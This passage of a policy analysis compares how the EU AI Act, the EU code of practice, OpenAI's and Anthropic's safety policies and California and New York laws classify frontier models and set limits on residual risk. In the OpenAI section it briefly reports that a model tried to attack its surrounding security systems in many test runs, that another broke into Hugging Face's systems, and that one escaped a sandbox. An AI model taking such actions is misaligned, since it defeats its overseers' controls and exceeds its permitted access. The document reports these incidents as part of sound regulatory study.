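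Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act "institutionalises" uncertainty instead of resolving it. Lawmakers did not know what harm general-purpose models might do, so they left the meaning of systemic risk open for the Commission, courts and developers to decide later. In Carey's view, the 10^25 threshold gives no real guidance because lawmakers derived it from past models and it does not identify the harms the law is meant to prevent. He compares it with EU rules on the mesh size of fishing nets, which were based on the idea that letting small fish escape would protect stocks. Scientists later questioned that idea because removing the largest fish could weaken the stock genetically.

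Carey goes too far when he denies that the threshold gives prospective certainty. A company can still use a threshold based on old models to work out today whether its next training run will trigger a notification. He also mistakenly describes FLOP as a rate per second, when the Act counts total operations, but this does not affect his main argument. He is more convincing about what happens after classification, when a provider may know that it has to mitigate systemic risks but not which risks count or how much mitigation is enough. The code of practice has to supply much of that detail.

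### What computation fails to measure

The European Commission calls training computation "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". One problem is that developers can get better results from the same computation by improving their methods or data. As *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* notes, an efficient model below the threshold may therefore have more dangerous capabilities than an inefficient one just above it.

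Developers can also improve a model by letting it do more computation when it answers a question. Carey points out that this could reduce the computation needed for training while increasing what the model can do. A company might use 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model and then let it work for an hour on each difficult problem. The presumption would not apply, even if the model did better than one that was trained with twice as much computation but answered immediately.

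Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, leaves another gap because the Commission does not require the developer to count the computation used to train the larger model. Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and distils it into a smaller one with another 10^24. The smaller model would be far below the threshold, although it may have inherited many of the larger one's abilities. A company that distils someone else's model may not know how much computation went into it, which is a practical reason for the exclusion, but that reason doesn't apply when the same company trained both models.

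Carey also objects that a model below the threshold could pose a systemic risk if someone used it in critical infrastructure. But critical infrastructure is one of the eight areas in Annex III, so a system used there may be high-risk whatever its model's size. His broader point about the division between models and systems is stronger. A system built on a powerful model may have only transparency duties if its use is not listed in Annex III, even if much of the danger comes from how the system gives the model access to tools or data.

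These gaps are easier to defend because computation is not the only test. The Commission can use the threshold as a first filter to identify which companies to examine before their models reach the market, and it can bring in some of the models the threshold misses by designating them. This works only if the threshold is set at roughly the right level and the Commission uses its power to designate.

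Counting mitigations would not close these gaps. A distilled model would be below the threshold whether or not its provider had trained it to refuse dangerous requests. To catch such models, the Commission would need better measurements of what they can do. It can already add benchmarks and other indicators of capability alongside the computing threshold.

### How negotiators settled the threshold

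The Commission's 2021 proposal had no class for powerful general-purpose models. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 forced the negotiators to decide whether to create one. The Parliament wanted binding duties for these models, then called foundation models. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing such duties. They argued that the risks come from how people apply AI rather than from the technology, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, at first without sanctions.

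France and Germany each had a young developer to consider, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which hoped to compete with much larger American companies. The three governments also had a principled argument, since the rest of the Act classifies AI systems mainly by use. But when customers build different products on the same powerful model, only the original developer can examine and change the model itself. Regulating each product separately would give that work to companies that often can't do it.

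In the December 2023 deal, the negotiators kept binding duties but limited the heaviest ones to models with systemic risk. They also kept codes of practice, which providers can use to show compliance. The computing threshold was therefore part of a compromise between regulating foundation models generally and relying on companies to regulate themselves. The three governments had objected mainly to binding duties on models themselves, rather than to a threshold that ignored mitigations.

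The threshold of 10^25 FLOP roughly matched the training compute of the leading models of the time. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports that the Commission placed models of the GPT-4 and Gemini class in a comparable range, although their developers had not published exact figures. Setting the threshold there limited the heavier duties to a few companies, but nobody had the evidence to establish a level of compute at which models become dangerous.

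### The pressure to move the threshold

By 2025 many more models were crossing the threshold. Carey puts the number above 10^25 FLOP at around 25. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), from the news service MLex, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and adding a way to rebut classification. The Act already had a rebuttal procedure, so they may have wanted a broader or simpler one.

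Under Article 51(3), the Commission must amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can therefore correct an outdated number without reopening the whole law, but a company planning a large training run cannot assume the threshold will stay the same.

Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on what the class is for. If it is for the most advanced models, as the definition of high-impact capabilities suggests, the threshold should rise as leading developers use more computation. But if it is for models capable of certain harms, better training methods are a reason to lower the threshold. Suppose a developer can now use 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model as capable as one that needed 10^25 in 2023. The new model is no less dangerous than the old one, but it is below the threshold. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would also exempt the model in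 the worked example from the presumption, even if that model could do more harm than any available in 2023.

France and Germany want to raise the threshold to relieve local companies, which has little to do with either purpose. That may be a legitimate aim, but it doesn't show that the companies' models pose less risk. Bengio's support for a revision suggests there is also a technical case, so the benefit to some governments doesn't settle whether the change is justified.

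The Commission planned to brief national governments in September 2025. By February 2026, an internal note had listed a review of the computing threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year and given lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). If the Commission follows that order, it will revise the threshold before clarifying what the threshold is meant to identify.

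In April, the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold, and tens of models were likely to cross it in the following months, MLex reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2026). By early December 2026, there was no public sign of an amended threshold, and there appeared to be no public record of a confirmed designation or a provider's challenge. The Commission keeps much of the information it receives confidential, so either a designation or a challenge could have happened without becoming known.

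The Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. By then, the scientific panel of 60 independent experts had held its first meeting, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants and high-risk AI*. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August.

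One set of requests covered safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but they reportedly included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The questions were about how providers were managing risk, so a company with good mitigations could use its answers to show that it was meeting its duties.

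## Limits on residual risk in the EU code of practice and developers' policies

Under paragraph 40 of the Commission's guidelines, mitigations cannot take a model out of the systemic-risk class, but they count when the provider decides whether it is safe enough to release. The AI Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not specify how much risk may remain. A code of practice and the developers' own policies give more detail, although both let the developer set the limit.

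### Limits on harm and limits on ability

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares two ways of setting a limit. A risk threshold limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. In the paper's example, the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, such as help terrorists develop a toxin. A developer whose model reaches that threshold must add safety measures before going ahead. By mid-2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published capability thresholds, but no developer appeared to have a clear limit on the harm it would accept.

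Older industries do have such limits. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Many industries require operators to keep reducing risks that fall between two such figures until the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

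Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because risk thresholds refer to the harm itself, whereas a developer can set a capability threshold at an ability that turns out to be harmless. A common unit, such as expected deaths, also lets a developer compare cyberattacks with biological weapons and set equally strict limits for both. Fixing the limit in advance makes it harder for the developer to call a risk estimate acceptable after seeing it. The developer also remains free to choose its mitigations, so the limit does not become outdated when someone invents a better filter.

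In a hypothetical example, such a limit bars a model from raising the yearly probability of a cyberattack causing €1 billion in damage by more than 0.1 percentage points. Twenty criminal groups would try to use the model, which would raise each group's chance of success by one percentage point. Without mitigations, the probability of at least one successful attack would rise by about 18 points. If mitigations had a 99% chance of stopping each group, the probability would rise by about 0.2 points, twice the limit. The developer could release the model only if the chance of stopping each group were at least 99.5%.

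The same figures yield a capability threshold. A model that adds no more than 0.005 percentage points to each group's chance stays within the limit even without mitigations. The developer could look for a task that only a more helpful model can do, such as finding unknown software flaws unaided, and require mitigations for any model that does it.

Nobody knows these numbers. If there were 40 groups, mitigations that stop 99.5% of them would no longer be enough. There is little data on past incidents, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know their models and users, and governments, which hold the intelligence about attackers. A developer that wants to release its model also has a reason to choose low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could check the estimates, or require outside assessors and have different people estimate each step towards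 an attack.

They therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds and use them to help set capability thresholds. They want companies to rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to go ahead, with risk thresholds only informing the decision until estimates improve. They also want regulators to work on risk thresholds, because they consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to define them.

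Even with good risk estimates, someone would have to choose the limit. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the yearly probability that regulators accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. That is a 100,000-fold difference among industries with far more experience of accidents than the AI industry.

Two years later, Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, still found no major AI framework that sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk. They propose that a public authority set the acceptable probability of failure and the range of conditions in which it applies. Testers would then feed the system many slightly altered inputs and calculate an upper bound on its failure rate, without seeing inside it. On small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, where researchers could also calculate the exact answer, the statistical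 estimates differed from it by less than 1% and took under 16 minutes instead of hours.

This method could suit a car's automatic braking, which Levy and Perl use to demonstrate it. It would also give Article 9(5) of the AI Act a measurable meaning for some high-risk systems. But the method treats failures as random and does not cover deliberate attacks, which cause all the harm in the cyberattack example. It also assumes that certain scores follow a normal distribution, which Levy and Perl acknowledge is not always true.

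### The code of practice, step by step

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models (2025) has a chapter on safety and security for models with systemic risk. Signing the code is voluntary. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text.

A provider first writes a framework explaining how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must finalize the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. For each risk, the provider defines tiers by what a model can do, and it may add estimates of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. The provider also describes the mitigations needed at each tier and justifies why its approach keeps the risk acceptable. The code thus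 relies mainly on capability thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues had recommended, and does not itself set the limit on acceptable risk.

Next, the provider identifies the risks its model poses. Four are compulsory:

- helping people carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- humans losing control of the model;
- enabling large-scale cyberattacks;
- manipulating people on a large scale.

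It then tests the model, works out how each harm could happen, and estimates its probability and severity. It can express the estimate as a number or a label such as "moderate".

The provider takes mitigations into account when it compares the results with its criteria. The more its case depends on a particular mitigation, the more thoroughly it must test that mitigation, including against people trying to defeat it. It must normally also use independent evaluators, although it may go ahead without them if an early search finds nobody qualified. Its report to the AI Office must compare the risk with mitigations in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. This lets the regulator roughly compare inherent and residual risk.

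The code also requires the provider to include an "appropriate" safety margin for errors in its tests, mitigations that stop working and later gains in the model's abilities, but doesn't specify the margin's size. Suppose a provider decides that no more than two in 100 dangerous requests may get through its safeguards, and in its tests one in 100 does. That margin would be far too small for the published rewording in the earlier example, which got 40 in 100 through.

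If the risk is unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, the provider must make it acceptable before proceeding. It may have to withhold the model, restrict access or recall a model already on the market. It must then add mitigations and assess the risks again from the beginning. The rule applies to development as well as release, so a provider may have to stop training a model even if it has no plans to release it.

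Each risk must be acceptable separately, and so must the overall risk. If only the separate risks were judged, a model could be just below four limits and still be too dangerous as a whole. US regulators faced a similar choice with rocket launches. They once limited each of three hazards to 30 in a million, but later replaced this with a limit of 100 in a million for all three combined.

The provider can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to approve its conclusion. It submits its report by the time of release, or up to 15 business days later if it has sent an interim version and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The report must include the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. These are probably the most useful part of the report for the AI Office, because it can look for them after release.

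CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers choose their own acceptable level of risk, but that fixing it in advance stops them from adjusting it just before a release. This restraint is limited, because a provider can still revise its framework if it records what changed and why, and it has five business days after confirming the revision to give the AI Office access. The AI Office would learn that a limit had been loosened, but possibly only after the provider had started using the new one.

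### Models that resemble an accepted one

A provider can do less work if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model has normally been through the full process, but it can also be one released before the code existed, provided there is no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A provider could therefore compare its model with one that nobody has assessed under the code.

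The new model must not score higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. It also must not create a materially different way for the harm to occur, or differ from the reference in any known way, including in its mitigations, that would materially increase the risk. If it qualifies, the provider does not need outside evaluators for that risk. If it qualifies for every identified risk, the provider can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report.

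Suppose a company releases a smaller, less capable version of an accepted model. It would probably qualify for the lighter treatment if it had the same filters, but not if the company removed them. A much more capable model with filters twice as good would not qualify, even if its residual risk was lower. Weak mitigations can therefore disqualify a model, but strong ones are rarely enough to qualify it. The rule resembles classification by inherent risk and has a similar rationale, which is that benchmark scores are easier to compare than the effectiveness of two sets of filters.

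### How OpenAI decided to release Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) assesses a model's abilities separately from its mitigations. It covers risks of severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or devise and carry out new attacks on such targets when given only a goal.

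In September 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, its first model at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because some of the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a browser's protective sandbox and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

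The published test results reflect the access OpenAI gives through Daybreak Blue, its cyber defence programme, rather than Astra's default settings, so they don't depend on whether Astra would normally agree to help an attacker.

OpenAI then had to decide whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It considered both attacks by malicious users and harmful actions the model might take on its own. In tests of whether a model can be tricked into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In 56% of runs of another test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task, while Astra never did. OpenAI also added monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity. It limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders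 wider access later. It concluded that the safeguards were sufficient and released Astra, which remained at the Critical level.

The refusal figures show an improvement but give little information about residual risk. If each attempt to trick Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. But attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has separate filters and can act against suspicious accounts, so the real chance may be much lower. *Path to Astra* does not estimate that chance or the probability of severe harm, and it does not say what probability would have been too high. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 framework, had already objected that the framework set no level of assurance for safeguards.

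The policy slowed development, though it is hard to tell whether OpenAI followed it exactly. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. It had paused some training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks after another of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and held back its largest training run until 28 August. Whether this counts as a halt depends on whether the duty to halt began with the suspicion in August or the formal classification in September.

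On 18 August, OpenAI also said it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Some rewriting was unavoidable, because the company had not settled its standard for Critical models when it published the 2025 version. But it was working on its rules for the most dangerous models while it was developing one and had commercial reasons to release it.

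### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also ties safety measures to capability thresholds. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the policy's pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards were not ready. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

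The argument for the change is serious. If a careful developer stops while less careful ones continue, the public may face the same dangers from models with weaker safeguards, and the careful developer will have less influence over how the technology develops. A pledge also does little good if the company expects to break it under pressure.

But a limit that depends on competitors is no longer based only on a model's residual risk. Anthropic might pause development of a model with inadequate safeguards if it is well ahead of its rivals, but it can continue developing the same model with the same safeguards if it is level with them. The Decoder reported that OpenAI has a related provision, under which it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Koessler and colleagues warned in 2024 that if companies treat the risk they expect from competitors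 as background risk, each may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

The EU code makes no explicit exception for a developer that has fallen behind. A signatory could still write criteria under which a risk is acceptable if similar models are already available, but it would have to defend that choice to the AI Office.

### Who should set the limit

Developers know the most about their own mitigations. OpenAI could test Astra with safeguards switched off, attack its own filters and change its training within weeks, while a parliament could do none of this. Governments also have trouble hiring people who can check such work. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter asked the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and, like Britain, to pay well above normal government salaries. A limit written by people who cannot test a model could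 easily be too strict for harmless models and too loose for dangerous ones.

The argument against letting developers set their own limits is that they profit from a release while other people bear much of the harm. Developers have also changed their limits. Before April 2025, OpenAI had said it would not release a model presenting more than a "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025). Its 2025 framework replaced this limit with a test of whether safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. Google DeepMind's policy was already in its third version by that November, when the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared company policies with the EU code. Three months later, Anthropic dropped its pledge.

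Policies need revising to stay useful, and some experts praised OpenAI's 2025 changes for clearer risk categories and more attention to new threats. But the company that benefits from a looser limit also decides whether to loosen it. At OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders makes recommendations, but the company's leadership makes the final decision, overseen by a committee of the company's board.

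Legislators have a better claim than companies to decide how much danger the public should accept. Setting a limit means deciding how much a life is worth and how cautious to be when the odds are unknown, and companies have no special expertise in either. It also means weighing harms against benefits. Maritime regulators have done this partly by using the revenue of aviation companies, but revenue would miss many of AI's benefits, such as scientific discoveries. A common legal limit would also weaken the argument about competitors, because no company under the same law could gain an advantage over the others by accepting more risk.

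Legislators lack a way to tell whether a company has met the limit. If a law allowed an increase of 0.1 percentage points in the yearly probability of a catastrophic cyberattack, one company might estimate an increase of 0.05 percentage points for its model and another 0.5 for a nearly identical one. The law would then favour the more optimistic company. Regulators could make their own estimates, but they would face the same shortage of data.

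For now, regulating how developers set and change their limits seems more practical than choosing a number for them. The EU code already does part of this by requiring criteria set in advance, tested mitigations and a written justification. Lawmakers could add a waiting period before a developer loosens a limit, so that a regulator has time to object, but let developers tighten limits immediately. The regulator would sometimes have to judge whether a change loosens a limit. When OpenAI replaced "medium risk" with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe harm, neither version stated a probability, so an official could not have compared two numbers.

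## State laws in California, New York and Colorado

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have set a legal limit on the residual risk of the largest AI models. The EU code leaves that limit to developers. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California and New York have since passed lighter laws with the same computing threshold. Colorado passed a law that classified systems by use, much as the EU does, but replaced it before it took effect.

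### What SB 1047 would have covered

The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP and that computation cost more than $100 million at market prices. This computing threshold is ten times the EU's, so the model in the earlier example, trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, would have been far below it. In its June analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the threshold, so the bill would not have applied to any model then known to exist.

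Because a model had to meet both conditions, the threshold would have moved with the price of computing. At $1 for every 10^18 operations, 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million. If the price halved, a developer would have to use 2 × 10^26 FLOP to reach the cost threshold, and a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would no longer be covered. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing figure by regulation each year, but only the legislature could have changed the cost figure, apart from adjustments for inflation. The committee accepted that this might become a problem if models trained with 10^26 FLOP turned out to be dangerous after they had become cheap to train.

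Before training, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also had to take reasonable care to add safeguards, and from 2026 it would have needed a yearly independent audit.

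Mitigations had no effect on whether a model was covered, but they counted towards these duties. Developers had to take safeguards into account "as appropriate" when testing a model, and the ban on release depended on the risk that remained. They also had to consider in testing what might happen if somebody later modified the model, including by removing its safeguards, so a developer that published its model's parameters could not have relied much on refusal training.

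The bill gave no figure for an unreasonable risk. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have compared the developer's protocol with those of others with comparably powerful models. That is easier than estimating the probability of a catastrophe, but weak safeguards would look normal if every large developer had them. The comparison was one of several factors, none of which was conclusive.

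### An exemption for harmless models

According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), the bill's early March version let a developer avoid most of these duties by making a "positive safety determination". To do so, the developer had to reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one, and certify this under penalty of perjury. Later drafts called the same idea a limited duty exemption.

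Good mitigations would not have qualified a developer for the exemption. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model (given it some additional training). Refusal training would therefore not have been enough, because the experts might undo it. A developer might have qualified if its model had never learned a dangerous method and could not easily learn it. The European Commission seems to draw a similar distinction in its guidelines between removing an ability and restricting its use.

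Very little training can change a model's behaviour, the Assembly committee's figures suggest. OpenAI had said that its models begin to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, which the committee estimated at about 200,000 tokens. Leaked and possibly unreliable figures put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as much. The committee used this comparison to question the bill's separate threshold for fine-tuned models. The comparison is also a reason to doubt that refusal training should decide a model's legal class.

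In June the committee removed the exemption, partly because developers had to claim it before training, when there was no model to examine. The California Chamber of Commerce had exaggerated, at least about the March version, in calling this a "catch-22" that would stop companies from training large models. Under that version, a developer that could not determine in advance that its model qualified could still train it under the bill's safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk remained, and claim the exemption after testing. But the Chamber was right that a claim made before training would be hard to support.

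The committee's other, weaker argument was that the bill assumed models above the threshold were inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them. Elsewhere in the same analysis, it conceded that models trained with 10^26 FLOP might be completely harmless. If so, the exemption would have excluded harmless models that the threshold wrongly covered. The committee could have answered the objection about timing by keeping the exemption only for models that had already been trained and tested.

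### Changes to reassure small developers

Lawmakers made several other changes to show that the bill would not affect small companies or people who modify open models. The March version had no cost threshold and also covered models that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports that Wiener added the $100 million threshold and removed the performance test in response to concerns about the bill's reach. Some supporters of regulation complained that these changes weakened the bill.

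In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the cost threshold would mostly have a political effect, because it made clear that the bill applied only to a handful of big companies. He reasoned that anyone spending less would soon be training a weaker model than others already had, and so could claim the limited duty exemption anyway. The committee later removed that exemption. After that, only the cost threshold kept companies behind the leaders outside the bill, so it mattered more than he had expected.

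In August, Wiener also added a cost threshold for fine-tuning. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on computing to fine-tune a covered model would have had no duties as a developer. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* presents this as protection for open-source developers, and stresses that no agency could have lowered the figure. But if someone later found a way to make a safe model dangerous for $1 million, no agency could have widened the definition in response.

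Each of these changes made it easier for a company to know that it was not covered, but none was based on evidence that a cheaper model was less dangerous.

### Newsom's objection

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) asked whether the threshold should depend on a model's cost and computation or on its "actual risks". He objected that smaller, specialised models might become as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system was used in high-risk environments, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

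Newsom's examples all concern where and how people use a system, although "actual risks" could also be read as residual risk. A hospital is a high-risk environment whether or not its chatbot has good filters. His argument therefore favours classifying systems by use, as the EU does in its list, and under that approach a developer could not have left the high-risk class by adding safeguards. He wanted companies to adopt safety protocols, but his message did not suggest that those with good ones should be exempt.

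Opponents had made a related argument before the veto. In its *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), NetChoice objected that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". The Chamber of Commerce argued that liability should rest with users who intend harm, because developers cannot foresee or block every use. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it.

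Supporters doubted that Newsom had vetoed the bill for being too narrow. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, did not believe this "for a second", and argued that Newsom would have been even less likely to sign a bill that also covered smaller models. He is probably right, since the same companies would have opposed it and many smaller ones would have joined them. But even if Newsom had other motives, his argument could still be correct.

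The better reply is that limits on use can be hard to enforce. *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* also asks how a state could enforce them against people using a model that was built unsafely. This is not much of a problem for hiring software, because the employer is known and an official can visit it. But a criminal group that uses a general model to attack a power grid will not register its intended purpose. For the harms in SB 1047, the developer was often the only party authorities could find beforehand, so it made sense to attach the duties to the model.

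This also answers part of the complaint about basic functions. A company might use a very large model only to correct spelling, but someone else could ask the same model about viruses. The developer would have tested the model for dangerous abilities and not have needed a separate protocol for the spelling tool.

Newsom's point about small models is harder to dismiss, for the reasons given earlier about computation as a proxy. Wiener had removed a performance test that would have covered at least some models that were trained cheaply but performed as well as large ones. He removed it to reassure critics who thought the bill was too broad, a few months before Newsom criticised the bill as too narrow.

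### Disclosure in place of a limit

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published their final report in June 2025. On 29 September 2025, a year after the veto, he signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. Newsom thus accepted the measure of size he had questioned in 2024, at the same level.

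The duties changed most. Under AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "large frontier developer", one with yearly revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework describing how it assesses and mitigates catastrophic risks. It must follow that framework and publish a summary of its assessments when it releases a model. Developers below the revenue threshold need only publish a basic report on each model and report serious incidents. The law does not ban releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

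Mitigations don't affect coverage under SB 53 either. A large developer must describe how it applies mitigations and how it reviews them before release, but it decides what is adequate. Releasing a model whose filter blocks 90% of dangerous requests would break the law if the developer's framework required 99%, but would be legal if the framework required only 90%. A developer can also lower the figure as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days, so it could probably release the model before anyone outside the company had read the justification.

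The revenue threshold is a poor guide to danger. If two companies each trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and one had revenue of $600 million and the other $400 million, only the first would have to publish a framework, even if the models were identical. The law counts revenue from the previous year, so a new company with rich investors and no sales could train one of the world's most capable models and be treated as a small developer. The threshold does have a practical justification unrelated to risk, which is that a company with more revenue can better afford the paperwork.

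The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the figure's increase from $100 million to $500 million among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". Lawmakers also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They removed a proposed power for the Attorney General to change which developers the law covers.

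Support widened after the concessions, although it is hard to say how much the concessions contributed. Anthropic had moved from cautious support for SB 1047 to support for SB 53. The Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet, which had opposed SB 1047, now said they would oppose SB 53 unless it was amended. The Chamber of Progress, another industry group, still opposed it. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to react to the latest changes.

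Bargaining sometimes weakened the bill, but it also broadened the definition of catastrophic risk. An earlier version, described by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, defined it as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people. The final version lowered that figure to 50.

### A rule for reviewing the definitions

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training whether the law will cover it, how complicated that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Where possible, it should prefer definitions that let companies determine this early and easily, and let outsiders verify it.

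These are close to the defenders' arguments for fixed thresholds, and they are now written into a statute. A definition based on residual risk would do badly on all of them. Revenue does better, but a private company's revenue may be hard for an outsider to confirm, and a fast-growing company may start training before it knows what it will earn that year.

How well a definition identifies dangerous models is important, but the criteria leave it out. The department must consider scientific evidence and keep the definitions at the "frontier" of AI development, but frontier models aren't necessarily dangerous, and less advanced models may be. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and that it might then need to legislate again.

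The department can only recommend changes. Under SB 1047, an agency could have changed the computing threshold, subject to approval by a board that included members from industry, academia and the open-source community. The new arrangement requires a vote to change the law, which gives companies more certainty but may leave an outdated threshold in force for longer.

### New York's amendments

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March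 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The original act applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amendments replaced this with California's revenue threshold. A company that had spent $150 million on training but earned only $200 million a year would have been a large developer under the original act but is not one under the amended act. The original also set a lower cost threshold of $5 million for certain models with capabilities similar to a larger model's, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Such a threshold could cover distilled models, which are a gap in the EU's presumption.

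According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the amended definition of a frontier model refers to training with more than 10^26 FLOP. Neither this compute threshold nor the revenue threshold depends on what a developer has done to make its model safer. Mitigations matter only for the safety protocols that large developers must write and publish.

| Law | Computing threshold | Money threshold | Where mitigations count |
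|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than $100 million in computing costs for the model | Testing, and a legal limit on risk at release |
| SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than $500 million in yearly revenue, for the main duties | The developer's published framework |
| RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than $500 million in yearly revenue, for the main duties | The developer's published safety protocols |

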